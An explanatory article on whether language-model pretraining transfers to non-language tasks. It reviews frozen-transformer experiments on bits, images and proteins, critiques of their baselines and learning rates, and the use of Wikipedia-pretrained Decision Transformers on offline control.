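# Transfer from language pretraining to control, reasoning and other non-language tasks

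## What does it mean for language training to transfer to something that is not language?

Transfer learning is the use of earlier training on one task to help a neural network learn another. A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and training changes the weights in small steps to bring the outputs closer to the right ones. The two tasks in transfer learning are usually similar. For example, an engineer might take a network that sorts photographs of everyday objects and train it further on photographs of birds. In cross-domain transfer, earlier training on one kind of data improves or worsens performance on a task that uses another kind. Researchers have reported that some networks trained to predict text later learned image classification, symbolic arithmetic or the control of simulated robots faster or better than networks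 with no earlier training.

### How a language model works

Most of these networks are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the OpenAI model behind several of the transfer experiments, this vector has 768 numbers. The model adds a second learned vector for the token's position, because the later layers would otherwise not account for the order of the tokens. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks (12 in the smallest GPT-2), and a final layer converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

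Training consists of next-token prediction. The model factors the probability of a text into one prediction per token,

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_l)=\prod_{i=1}^{l}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

and training raises the probability that the model assigns to the token that really comes next. The text supplies its own right answers, so nobody has to label it.

Each block has two main parts. Self-attention moves information between positions. The block multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value, and combines them by the formula

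$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, $d_k$ is the length of a query or key, and softmax turns a row of scores into positive proportions that add up to one.

In the sequence "the cat sat", with $d_k=4$, the query for "sat" might have dot products of 0, 4 and 2 with the keys for "the", "cat" and "sat". Dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives 0, 2 and 1, and softmax turns these into proportions of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If the three values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output for "sat" is their weighted sum, (0.33, 0.91), most of which comes from "cat". The output for "cat" would use only "the" and "cat", because a mask removes later positions. Without the mask, the model could read off the token it has to predict. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps long vectors from producing scores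 so large that softmax passes on almost no training signal. A real layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and joins the results.

The feedforward layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A residual connection adds each part's input to its output, so $x$ becomes $x+f(x)$ and a part that outputs zero leaves the vector unchanged. Layer normalization keeps the numbers in a steady range by subtracting the mean of a vector's entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and then applying a learned scale and shift. None of this arithmetic is specific to words, so a block takes a list of vectors and returns a list of the same shape whatever the vectors represent.

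### Giving a text model other kinds of data

Pretraining is the first, large round of training on general data, and fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained network on a particular task. During fine-tuning, an experimenter may let every weight change, or may keep the pretrained weights fixed ("frozen") and train only the parts around them.

A text model can be adapted to another modality (a kind of data, such as images, sound or protein sequences) in two ways. The first is to replace the network's input and output layers. In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) cut images of handwritten digits into 64 patches of four by four pixels. They trained one new linear layer to turn the 16 brightness values of each patch into a 768-number vector, and another to turn the last output vector into scores for the ten digits. They fed in strings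 of bits and chains of amino acids in the same way. In their main experiments, they kept the attention and feedforward weights frozen and trained less than 0.1% of the network.

The other route is to write the data out as text. One of the tasks in that paper, ListOps, is to find the value of expressions such as [ MAX 4 3 [ MIN 2 3 ] 1 0 ], which is 4. An experimenter could type this into a language model's prompt. But pretraining on code and mathematics would already have shaped the model's embeddings for digits, brackets and the word MAX, and the model might do well because it had seen similar expressions before. New input layers remove that advantage because they represent the symbols with vectors that were not pretrained. Any benefit from pretraining then has to come from the body of the network, so using new input layers is a stricter test of transfer than writing the data as text.

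It is not perfectly strict, because the new input layer is also trained and can find whatever vectors the body processes usefully. Lu and colleagues describe this as learning how to query the transformer. *Learning Modality Knowledge Alignment for Cross-Modality Transfer* (2024) identifies the underlying assumption that knowledge useful for the source data is similar enough to knowledge useful for the target data to be reused. Putting the same trainable layers around a body with random weights tests whether this assumption holds.

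### Transfer as a gain over a random start

A high score after fine-tuning is no evidence of transfer by itself, since a network that began with random weights might have reached it too. Transfer is the difference between the two:

$$T(B)=S_{\text{pretrained}}(B)-S_{\text{random}}(B),$$

where $S$ is the score on the target task and $B$ is the training budget spent on that task. Random initialization, in which chance sets the starting weights, is the baseline. The budget may be counted in examples, training steps, computing power or human time, so long as it is equal for both networks. When $T$ is below zero the transfer is negative, and He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, define negative transfer in just this way, as doing worse than a baseline trained only on the target with the same target budget. The networks must also match in everything except the thing transferred.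 In 32 of the 125 robot-learning claims from 2022 to 2026 that He and Xu graded, the conditions under comparison differed in something else as well, such as model size or the amount of data, or the paper left the budgets unclear.

This budget excludes pretraining. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) uses the term weak transfer for comparisons that leave out earlier training, and strong transfer for those that count it. By the strong standard, training on billions of words to recognise ten digits is wasteful. The weak standard suits the scientific question of whether training on text gives the network anything useful for another task.

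The gain can take three forms. One is a better final score, after training has stopped producing improvement. Another is speed, in training steps to convergence or to some threshold. The last is a saving in data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measure this saving as effective data transferred: the additional target data that a network of the same size would need, starting from random weights, to reach the same loss (prediction error). In their worked example a network with 40 million weights, pretrained on text, saw 300,000 characters of the programming language Python. To match it, a network without pretraining would have needed about a thousand times as much Python again. (Older work on transfer also uses jumpstart, the advantage before any training on the target. It hardly applies when the input and output layers are new, because the network then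 starts at chance.)

These gains need not occur together. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) took networks pretrained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned them to detect eye disease in images of the retina. With the full set of some 250,000 images, pretraining raised the score of ResNet-50, a standard image network, from 96.4% to 96.7%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. With 5,000 images, it raised the score from 92.2% to 94.6%. Pretraining also sped up learning, even where it barely changed the final score. A smaller network trained on 5,000 images gained only 0.3 points from pretraining, so the size of the gain depends on the network as well as the amount of data.

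Text pretraining can even hurt performance when target data is plentiful. Hernandez and colleagues found that, with a large amount of Python to train on, their smallest networks did worse with text pretraining than without it. They called this effect ossification, on the idea that pretraining leaves the weights in a state from which they no longer adapt well. They add that better tuning might have removed the effect. A claim that text pretraining "helps" is therefore incomplete without the specific gain and the amount of target data.

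### What a claim of transfer has to survive

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the best rate for a pretrained network may not be the best for a randomly initialised one. Lu and colleagues used a single rate, 0.001, for all but one of their tasks. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, repeated four of those tasks with rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. They compared pretrained and random starting weights, each with the body frozen and unfrozen, and chose the rate for each of these four arms on validation data separate from the final test data. The ranking of the arms changed with the rate. On ListOps, every rate they tried between 0.00001 and 0.001 produced a different order. On one of the image tasks, 0.001 was just below the rate at which the unfrozen networks collapsed, which gave the frozen ones an advantage.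 The baseline therefore needs as much tuning as the favoured method. He and Xu cite work on robot vision in which a well-tuned network without pretraining caught up with the pretrained ones.

An apparent transfer effect may also be due to chance. A random seed fixes the starting values of any new weights and the order of the training examples, so changing the seed changes the score. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the spread between runs that differed only in their seed was roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually report as an error bar. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), accuracy on one standard language task had a variance of 18.2 across five seeds, a standard deviation of more than four points, which is larger than many reported transfer effects.

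Repeated runs are still not the norm. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that comparisons of pretraining methods for models with billions of weights often use one run per method. Of the 185 transfer claims that He and Xu graded, 78.4% isolated what was transferred, but only 8.1% also gave both the number of trials or seeds and a measure of spread. Even using several seeds can understate the uncertainty. Raghu and colleagues, following standard practice, started all their repeated runs from the same pretrained weights, so their spread leaves out any variation that repeating the pretraining would have added.

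A real and repeatable gain from pretraining may still not come from what the network learned. Pretraining changes the overall size of the weights, and better-scaled weights can speed up learning on their own. To control for this, experimenters test a random network with matched weight statistics. For each matrix, they compute the mean and standard deviation of the pretrained entries and draw new entries from a normal distribution with those two values. This preserves the scale of the weights but removes every learned pattern. *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (Wu, Li and Liang, 2022) gives the example of a matrix with entries −1, 2, 2 and 5, whose replacement entries are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 2.4.

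How much this control recovers is best put as a share of the gap between a random and a pretrained start:

$$\text{share}=\frac{S_{\text{control}}-S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{pretrained}}-S_{\text{random}}}.$$

In the retina experiments with 10,000 images, ResNet-50 scored 93.3% from random weights, 94.4% with matched statistics and 94.8% with the pretrained weights, so the statistics alone recovered nearly three quarters of the gain. Wu and colleagues took their statistics from a network pretrained on an artificial task and closed 39% of the gap to language pretraining, averaged over six tasks. Lowering only the starting scale of the layer normalization before attention closed 21%. Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, traced the effect to particular layers of a small image network. When they shrank the pretrained last layer's weights back to their original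 scale, the speed-up from that layer vanished. Doing the same to the earlier, convolutional layers made almost no difference, so the speed-up from those layers came from something other than scale. They conclude that weight scale "should always be accounted for".

The last control experiment keeps pretraining but removes the meaning from the data. Wu and colleagues found that pretraining a transformer to copy strings of random tokens closed 46% of the gap, and pretraining it to copy them with repeated tokens left out closed 65%. Yu and Guth pretrained a network on images of random pixels with arbitrary labels, and it then memorised labels for real photographs sooner. For a stretch of training, an epoch (one pass through the data) on random pixels saved more than one epoch on the photographs. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a similar result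 for control tasks, where randomly generated tokens prepared a Decision Transformer, a transformer that treats control as sequence prediction, at least as well as Wikipedia did.

Pretraining gives the network a better starting point even when the data is meaningless, so the transfer is real, but this benefit cannot be credited to language. Where text works better than meaningless data, only the difference still needs an explanation in terms of language. Wu and colleagues found such a difference even on translating between programming languages and predicting chemical reactants. Across all six tasks, ten thousand steps of training on Wikipedia closed 77% of the gap, against 65% for the best of their simple copying tasks.

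### When transfer is surprising

Transfer is surprising when the pretraining data and the target task have no evident subject matter in common. This is a steadier criterion than an unexpectedly high score, because whether a score is unexpected depends on what people happened to expect.

Much impressive performance fails this test. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, argue that a language stores thousands of ready-made abstractions, such as number words, and that a network good enough at predicting text learns perceptual and causal relationships as well as grammar. If so, a language model that diagnoses a patient from a written description is drawing on what people have written about illness. The thousandfold saving that Hernandez and colleagues measured is also large but not very surprising, because English and Python overlap,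 and the team had to consider whether small amounts of Python had slipped into their text. A gain of a few points of accuracy in recognizing digits from raw brightness values would be more surprising, because it is hard to see which sentence in the training text could have helped.

The word "evident" allows for similarities in form. Lu and colleagues suggest that proteins may suit a language model because they too are chains of discrete units with something like a grammar. Copying an earlier item is also useful in almost any sequence. Lupyan and colleagues expect content to matter more for the distinctively human abilities. They predict that a network trained only on nonlinguistic data would struggle with analogy and with reasoning about other minds, and they propose testing this by comparing such networks with language-trained ones on nonlinguistic versions of the same tasks.

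## Can a network trained on text handle images, bits and proteins with its core frozen?

Lu and colleagues reported in 2021 that, on seven tasks that contain no words, GPT-2 with frozen attention and feedforward weights was about as accurate as transformers trained in full on each task. They proposed that a language model's attention layers perform computation that suits any kind of sequence, which they called universal computation.

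For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the trained weights are a new input layer (13,056), a new output layer (7,680), the position vectors (49,152) and the scales and shifts of layer normalization (36,864). They total 106,752, or 0.086% of GPT-2's 124 million weights. None of them links one position in the sequence to another, so if a photograph's class depends on two distant patches, only the frozen attention layers can combine information from them.

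### Seven tasks without words

Two of the tasks use strings of bits. In bit memory, the network receives five strings of 1,000 bits, then a copy of one of them with about half its bits hidden. It has to restore the original. In bit XOR, it receives two strings of five bits, one bit at a time, and has to output 1 wherever the strings differ and 0 wherever they match. For 10110 and 01100, the answer is 11010. Each output bit depends on two inputs five positions apart. Neither input alone predicts the output, so a network that cannot combine them scores 50%.

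ListOps expressions have to be evaluated from the innermost brackets outward. In [ MAX 2 [ MIN 7 5 ] 3 ], the inner brackets give the smaller of 7 and 5, which is 5. The whole expression is then the largest of 2, 5 and 3, which is also 5. Expressions in the actual task are hundreds of symbols long.

Three tasks use images. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, the network receives each image as 64 patches. Sequential CIFAR-10 is harder because the network receives each photograph in grey, one pixel at a time, as a row of 1,024 numbers, and has to discover which pixels were neighbours. The last task, remote homology detection, is to read a protein's chain of amino acids and choose its folded shape from 1,195 possibilities. The test proteins come from evolutionary groups that are absent from the training data.

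### The gain over random frozen weights

The main comparison between the frozen and fully trained networks was not like for like. On CIFAR-10, for example, the frozen network scored 72.1% and the fully trained one 70.3%, but the frozen network had 36 layers and the other had three, because deeper networks were unstable when fully trained. For ListOps, sequential CIFAR-10 and the protein task, Lu and colleagues took the fully trained scores from other papers.

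A second comparison was much more closely matched. Every network had 12 frozen layers, and the frozen weights were either random or came from earlier training on text, the bit memory task or labelled photographs. The network trained on photographs also differed slightly in design, since it had no mask over later positions. The scores are test accuracies in percent.

| Task | Text | Random | Bit memory | Images |
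|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory | 100 | 75.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Bit XOR | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ListOps | 38.4 | 34.3 | 35.4 | 37.4 |
| MNIST | 98.0 | 91.7 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.2 | 61.7 | 62.6 | 72.5 |
| Sequential CIFAR-10 | 38.6 | 36.1 | 36.7 | 43.0 |
| Remote homology | 12.7 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 7.5 |

Pretraining on text helped most on bit memory, where the difference in accuracy understates the gain. About half the bits are visible, so a network can score 75% by copying those and guessing the rest. The random network scored close to that, which means it recalled almost none of the hidden bits, while the pretrained network recalled them all. Pretraining did not improve accuracy on XOR, and it added between 2.5 and 6.5 points on the other five tasks.

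Pretraining on photographs worked better than pretraining on text for both versions of CIFAR-10, as one would expect. On proteins, text worked best, and the other two kinds of pretraining did worse than no pretraining. This fits the idea that protein chains resemble language, but it is a single result, and proteins were the only task for which Lu and colleagues had adjusted the learning rate to suit the frozen text model.

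Not every text-trained model showed the benefit. BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words, matched GPT-2 on ListOps and CIFAR-10. But T5 and Longformer, also transformers trained on text, scored only 15.4% and 17.0% on ListOps, far below the 34.3% scored by a GPT-2 with random weights.

Text pretraining also shortened training on most tasks. On XOR, the pretrained network converged in a fortieth of the steps needed without pretraining, though its final accuracy was no higher. It needed a quarter of the steps on bit memory and MNIST, a third on ListOps and half on sequential CIFAR-10. It was no faster on CIFAR-10 or the proteins.

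An experiment on depth gives a better idea of what the pretrained layers contribute. Lu and colleagues kept only the first few layers of the pretrained and random networks, left the input layer random and untrained, and trained the output layer and layer normalization on ListOps. With one layer, both networks scored 17%. With two, the pretrained network scored 36% and the random one 16%. With six, they scored 38% and 35%. The pretrained network needed only two layers to combine information from different tokens, while the random network needed more.

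When they trained the output layer alone, 12 pretrained layers scored 33%, and random layers stayed at 17% even when there were 24 of them. The same experiments show how much the few trainable weights can do. On XOR, a frozen random network scored 50% with a trained output layer, and 100% once layer normalization was trainable too. (Random weights with GPT-2's own weight statistics recovered most of the gain on MNIST but none of it on CIFAR-10.)

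### How one learning rate reversed the ranking

When Lu and colleagues unfroze the pretrained network, its accuracy fell from 68.2% to 32.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.6% to 21.0% on sequential CIFAR-10, which suggested that freezing protected what the network had learned from text. They had kept their usual learning rate for these runs, though, and noted that it was suboptimal. When Rothermel and colleagues chose the rate using validation data, the same unfrozen network scored 77.7% on CIFAR-10 and 67.8% on sequential CIFAR-10.

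The reason is how far each step moves the network. Both teams used Adam, a training algorithm that changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the error signal. The entries of GPT-2's matrices typically start at around 0.02 in size, so a rate of 0.001 can change one by a twentieth in a single step. When 124 million weights all move that far, training easily breaks down. The same rate is much safer for a frozen network, because its matrices stay fixed and its layer normalization scales, which start at 1, change by only a thousandth. Tuning the learning rate therefore made almost no difference to the frozen random network on CIFAR-10 (61.7% before, 61.8% after), but it more than doubled the score of the unfrozen pretrained one.

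The ListOps data had a separate fault. Its items run from 500 to 2,000 tokens, but the code that Lu and colleagues released cut each one off after 512. The code also dropped the closing brackets, because they are neither letters nor digits. Without them, [ MAX 2 [ MIN 7 5 ] 3 ], which equals 5, looks the same as [ MAX 2 [ MIN 7 5 3 ] ], which equals 3. No network could have solved the long items from the remaining text. The comparison of depths is still fair, since both networks received the same damaged data, but a score of 36% is weak evidence that a network can evaluate nested expressions.

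Rothermel and colleagues restored the brackets, lengthened the input to 2,000 tokens, and then ran the 12-layer GPT-2 with three seeds per condition. They left out the two bit tasks, which the transformers had already solved, and the protein task, which the released code did not support. The table shows mean test accuracy in percent and the standard error across seeds.

| Starting weights and training | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Sequential CIFAR-10 |
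|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, frozen | 38.9 ± 0.3 | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 61.8 ± 0.2 | 44.2 ± 0.3 |
| Text, frozen | 46.1 ± 0.3 | 98.5 ± 0.1 | 66.3 ± 0.0 | 54.7 ± 1.4 |
| Random, fully trained | 57.6 ± 0.8 | 98.7 ± 0.0 | 77.8 ± 0.2 | 62.0 ± 0.7 |
| Text, fully trained | 56.3 ± 0.9 | 99.0 ± 0.0 | 77.7 ± 0.1 | 67.8 ± 0.3 |

After tuning, the frozen network pretrained on text still beat the frozen random network on all four tasks, but the size of its lead changed. On MNIST the lead shrank from 6.3 points to 0.5, because the random network improved from 91.7% to 98.0%. On sequential CIFAR-10 it grew from 2.5 points to 10.5.

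Full training from random weights beat the frozen text model on every task, by 7 to 12 points on all but MNIST, contradicting the claim that freezing does not reduce performance. The frozen networks mostly lacked the capacity to fit the data. At the end of training on CIFAR-10, the frozen text model classified 67.8% of its own training images correctly, compared with 98.7% for the same model fully trained.

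Among the fully trained networks, pretraining on text clearly helped only on sequential CIFAR-10. It added 0.3 points on MNIST, and the differences on ListOps and CIFAR-10 are within the noise. Rothermel and colleagues report a gain of 4.8 points on sequential CIFAR-10 in the body of their paper, but the scores in their table differ by 5.8. The table is more reliable because the same two scores appear in their comparison of model sizes, where a six-layer version also gained 5.8 points (65.5% against 59.7%). Either figure is several times the standard error.

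Pretraining on text also sped up full training, though again not on every task. To match the frozen text model's best score on sequential CIFAR-10, a fully trained model needed 53,000 steps when it started from the text-pretrained weights and 180,000 when it started from random ones. On ListOps the text-pretrained model was slower, needing 190,000 steps against 100,000.

*Frozen Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Grover and colleagues, 2022), the conference version of the original study, keeps the statement that language pretraining "can improve performance and compute efficiency" on non-language tasks. That statement agrees with the new table, but the protein result still comes from the original experiment.

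### What a random transformer can already do

A network with its core frozen at random weights scored 61.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. Later work explains why this baseline is so strong. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze two-layer transformers at their random starting weights and trained only the embeddings and the output layer. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, these networks scored 100% on adding numbers modulo 199, adding ten-digit numbers, checking whether brackets balance, and finding the value stored next to a given marker in a list. With vectors of 16 numbers, they scored 1.3% on modular addition and 7.5% on the marker task.

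Zhong and Andreas's explanation is that a wide random network already contains many computations, each of which operates on a small subspace of its vectors. Training the embeddings steers the inputs into a subspace where the random layers happen to compute something useful. To test this, they trained the embeddings of random networks to imitate other small transformers. The error rose sharply as the imitated network's vectors grew from 12 numbers to 32, which suggests steering works only for computations that need few dimensions.

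Training only the input and output layers of a random network is also a poor way to store facts. The random transformer memorised 4.5% of a set of arbitrary pairings, while a fully trained one of the same size memorised 80.5%. On simple children's stories, a random network with vectors of 512 numbers predicted text about as well as a fully trained one with vectors of 32.

*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) tested transformers with frozen random query and key weights, training the rest of the network. They matched ordinary transformers on several algorithmic tasks and formed induction circuits, pairs of attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Networks could not form these circuits when the attention scores themselves were random and fixed, and so did not depend on the input. *Training-Free Universal Approximation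 by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make an entirely random transformer reproduce a kernel estimator, a classical method that predicts a value by averaging known examples according to their similarity.

A pretrained core was no more accurate than a random one on XOR, and pretraining can also fail to help in other fields. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compared frozen models pretrained on recordings of brain activity with randomly initialised versions of the same models. The random version did at least as well for three of six models on classifying sleep stages, and for three of six on recognising emotions. The scores of two random versions of the same model differed by 0.03 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and in one case by 0.115, so the baseline needs several random initialisations.

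Freezing random weights can be an advantage. In *Prior-Fitted and Frozen Scorers for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a transformer with frozen random weights scored how well different kinds of data belonged together. It matched or beat the best tuned alternative on three of four datasets.

### Newer models and a weak baseline

In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) repeated the frozen test with six layers from the middle of Gemma 4 31B, a Google model about 250 times the size of the smallest GPT-2. Bektursun describes its weights as trained only on text. The tasks were copying bit strings, adding binary numbers and running a cellular automaton in which each new cell is the XOR of two neighbours. The pretrained layers had per-bit errors of 0.18, 0.21 and 0.25 on these tasks, compared with about 0.30, 0.38 and 0.48 for frozen random layers and 0.5 for guessing.

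The random control had a different design, similar to GPT-2 but as wide as Gemma. A Gemma with random weights would have been an unfairly weak control, because Gemma does not divide its attention scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, and with random weights this concentrates nearly all attention on one position. The experiment also used only two to six seeds. Even so, its result agrees with Rothermel and colleagues' finding that pretrained frozen layers are better than random ones.

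Bektursun's results also match the earlier finding that freezing hurts performance, with one exception. A small transformer trained from scratch had an error of 0.07 on copying and 0.001 on matching brackets, where the frozen Gemma layers had an error of 0.027. On associative recall, where the network must return the item stored with a given key, the frozen layers had an error of 0.05 and the small transformer 0.44, close to guessing. This gap may reflect how the small transformer was trained rather than an advantage of frozen text weights, because Bektursun tried only two learning rates for it, and the random networks of Zhong and Andreas solved a similar recall task perfectly.

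The same doubt applies to the largest new gain in full training. Luo and Shen (2026), in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, trained all the weights of two language models on CIFAR-10. Starting from text-pretrained rather than random weights raised the accuracy of GPT-2 from 86.0% to 87.1%, and that of Meta's larger Llama 3.2 1B from 79.7% to 89.4%. All runs used a learning rate of 0.001. With random weights the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so part of its 9.7-point gain may reflect a badly tuned baseline. *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* (2025) is more convincing on this point because it tested a range of learning rates, and text pretraining lowered the error in time-series forecasting under most of the settings it tried. Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, also report that language-model weights are a useful starting point for image models.

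Even with a tuned learning rate, a network trained from random weights may not be a strong baseline. In *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (Coser, Zollo and colleagues, 2026), transformers trained from random weights scored 40% on ListOps and 50% on sequential CIFAR-10. When they first learned to fill in hidden parts of the same training inputs, without labels, the scores rose to 56% and 72%. Some of the improvement remained when the transformers did this first stage on another dataset in the same benchmark.

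Coser and colleagues trace the problem to attention, which the networks barely learned from labels alone. When they froze the attention weights at random values, the ListOps score stayed at 40% and the sequential CIFAR-10 score rose from 50.3% to 53.5%. Pretraining gave the attention layers a useful preference for nearby positions, which training with labels could then build on.

This could explain the one clear gain that Rothermel and colleagues found in full training. On sequential CIFAR-10, their text model correctly classified 91.0% of the training images, compared with 74.1% for the randomly initialised one, so pretraining on text had made the network easier to train. On ListOps, their randomly initialised network already scored 57.6%, about as high as Coser and colleagues got with the extra stage, so text pretraining had little room to help. The two teams used different networks and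 settings, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it holds, text pretraining helped on sequential CIFAR-10 mainly by giving attention a better starting point, and pretraining on unlabelled images from the task itself could have done that at least as well.

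## Does training on Wikipedia help an agent learn to walk in simulation?

In control, every movement changes the situation that the controller must handle next, so small errors can build up until a simulated walker falls over. Control is therefore less tolerant of errors than handwritten digit recognition, where misreading one digit doesn't affect the next.

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train such a controller, or agent. At each time step the agent observes a state, such as the angles and speeds of its joints. It then chooses an action, such as the force to apply at each joint, and receives a number called a reward. The aim is to maximise the total reward, called the return. Most agents learn by trial and error, but in offline reinforcement learning the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. The recordings may come from a mediocre controller, so copying them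 is not enough.

### Control as sequence prediction

The Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, treats offline reinforcement learning as a prediction task much like language modelling. Each time step $t$ of a recording contributes three items to the sequence: the return-to-go $\hat R_t$, the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$, in that order. The return-to-go is the reward still to come from that step onward. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the recording has $N$ steps, then

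$$\hat R_t=r_t+r_{t+1}+\dots+r_N.$$

Suppose a recording has three steps with rewards of 2, 1 and 3. The returns-to-go are 6, 4 and 3, and the sequence is 6, $s_1$, $a_1$, 4, $s_2$, $a_2$, 3, $s_3$, $a_3$. The network learns to predict each action from everything before it, and its loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. It therefore learns which actions preceded high or low returns. When the agent acts on its own, the user sets the first return-to-go. If the user sets it to 8 and the first action earns 2, the next return-to-go is 6. The agent may still earn less than the user asked for.

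New linear layers convert the returns, states and actions into vectors, as they did for image patches, so the body of the network can start from a language model's weights.

Most of the experiments use three simulated bodies: Hopper, which has one leg, Walker2d, which has two, and HalfCheetah, which runs on a front and a back leg. The recordings come from a public collection called D4RL. Its "medium" datasets record a partly trained controller, "medium-replay" records such a controller while it was learning, and "medium-expert" adds recordings of an expert to the medium data. On the usual scale, random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100.

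### The gain from Wikipedia

Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, pretrained a small transformer on more than 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, then fine-tuned all of its weights on each control dataset separately. It had three layers, one attention head and 596,000 weights, the same as the standard Decision Transformer for these tasks. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, ImageGPT and the text encoder of CLIP in the same way. CLIP is an OpenAI model that matches captions to images, and ImageGPT has a design like GPT-2's but learned to predict pixels.

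During fine-tuning, they added two terms to the loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{action}}+\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\cos}+\lambda_2\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}.$$

The term $\mathcal L_{\cos}$ rewards the network for making each input vector point in nearly the same direction as some cluster of word embeddings. The term $\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}$ is ordinary next-token prediction, which continues training the network on text. Their multipliers, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, shrink to zero over the first 5,000 of 100,000 training steps. On the medium datasets, the Wikipedia network averaged 6.3 points more than the Decision Transformer. Removing $\mathcal L_{\cos}$ lowered the Wikipedia network's average by only 0.7 points, and removing $\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}$ lowered it by only 0.3.

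The table shows average scores over nine datasets, three for each body. The count for GPT-2 leaves out its word embeddings.

| Starting weights | Size of network (millions of weights) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.6 | 74.7 |
| Wikipedia | 0.6 | 78.3 |
| GPT-2 | 84 | 80.1 |
| CLIP text encoder | 38 | 76.3 |
| ImageGPT | 84 | 3.7 |

The Wikipedia network is best compared with the random one, because the two are the same size. Nearly half of the Wikipedia network's gain came from one dataset, Hopper medium, where the score rose from 67.6 to 82.1. The scores for random weights were published by Chen and colleagues, but Reid and colleagues reran the same program and got almost the same average, 74.5.

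GPT-2's higher score is unlikely to come from its size alone. On the medium-expert datasets, randomly initialised networks did worse as they grew from 0.6 million to 84 million weights, probably because they overfitted the recordings. Networks pretrained on Wikipedia improved over the same range.

Freezing the pretrained body hurt performance, as it did in Rothermel and colleagues' experiments. On the medium datasets, the frozen Wikipedia-pretrained network scored 26.4 on HalfCheetah, 63.3 on Walker2d and 57.7 on Hopper. A network of the same size, trained in full from random weights, scored 42.6, 74.0 and 67.6.

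Reid and colleagues also report that pretraining made training three to six times faster. On the medium-expert datasets, the Wikipedia network took 36 to 48 minutes to come within two points of its best score. The Decision Transformer took between 2 hours 47 minutes and 3 hours 23 minutes, and GPT-2 took between 62 and 92 minutes. However, they timed the Decision Transformer with Chen and colleagues' program and the pretrained networks with their own, so the reported speedup includes any difference in speed between the two programs. It also leaves out the six hours of pretraining.

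A more serious problem is early stopping. Reid and colleagues tested each agent in the simulator every 5,000 steps and reported its best result. An engineer with only recordings could not do this, because finding the best stopping point requires running the agent. The highest of twenty noisy measurements also overstates the typical score, especially for networks whose scores fluctuate most. The main results come from only three seeds, although a comparison with ten seeds also favoured the Wikipedia network over the Decision Transformer.

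### Does GPT-2 bring a way of using context?

Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, compared GPT-2 and ImageGPT with a randomly initialised network with GPT-2's architecture, using the three medium datasets. On Hopper, GPT-2 scored 79.5 and the random network scored 67.7. The difference was 0.2 points on each of the other two bodies.

To find the source of the advantage, Takagi measured how much fine-tuning changed each layer's output, using a similarity score that is high when two sets of vectors arrange the same inputs in the same way. Fine-tuning changed GPT-2's outputs more than the random network's, and by a large amount in almost every layer, but it changed GPT-2's weights less. This is possible because residual connections carry a change in an early layer to all later ones.

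Takagi also looked at gradients, the directions in which training examples push the weights. These conflicted more in the pretrained networks than in the random one, which may be why the pretrained weights moved less. GPT-2's layers also carried less information about the inputs and the correct actions, according to an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Takagi inferred that GPT-2 was relying on something in the weights that fine-tuning had not changed, rather than simply fitting the recordings better.

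One possible explanation was the ability to handle context. Takagi tested this by cutting the input from 20 time steps to one, so the network received only the present step. GPT-2 learned faster than the randomly initialized network on all three bodies, but the final scores differed on only one of them.

| Body | GPT-2, one time step | Random weights, one time step |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 83.7 | −0.2 |
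| HalfCheetah | 47.7 | 49.0 |
| Walker2d | 69.0 | 69.1 |

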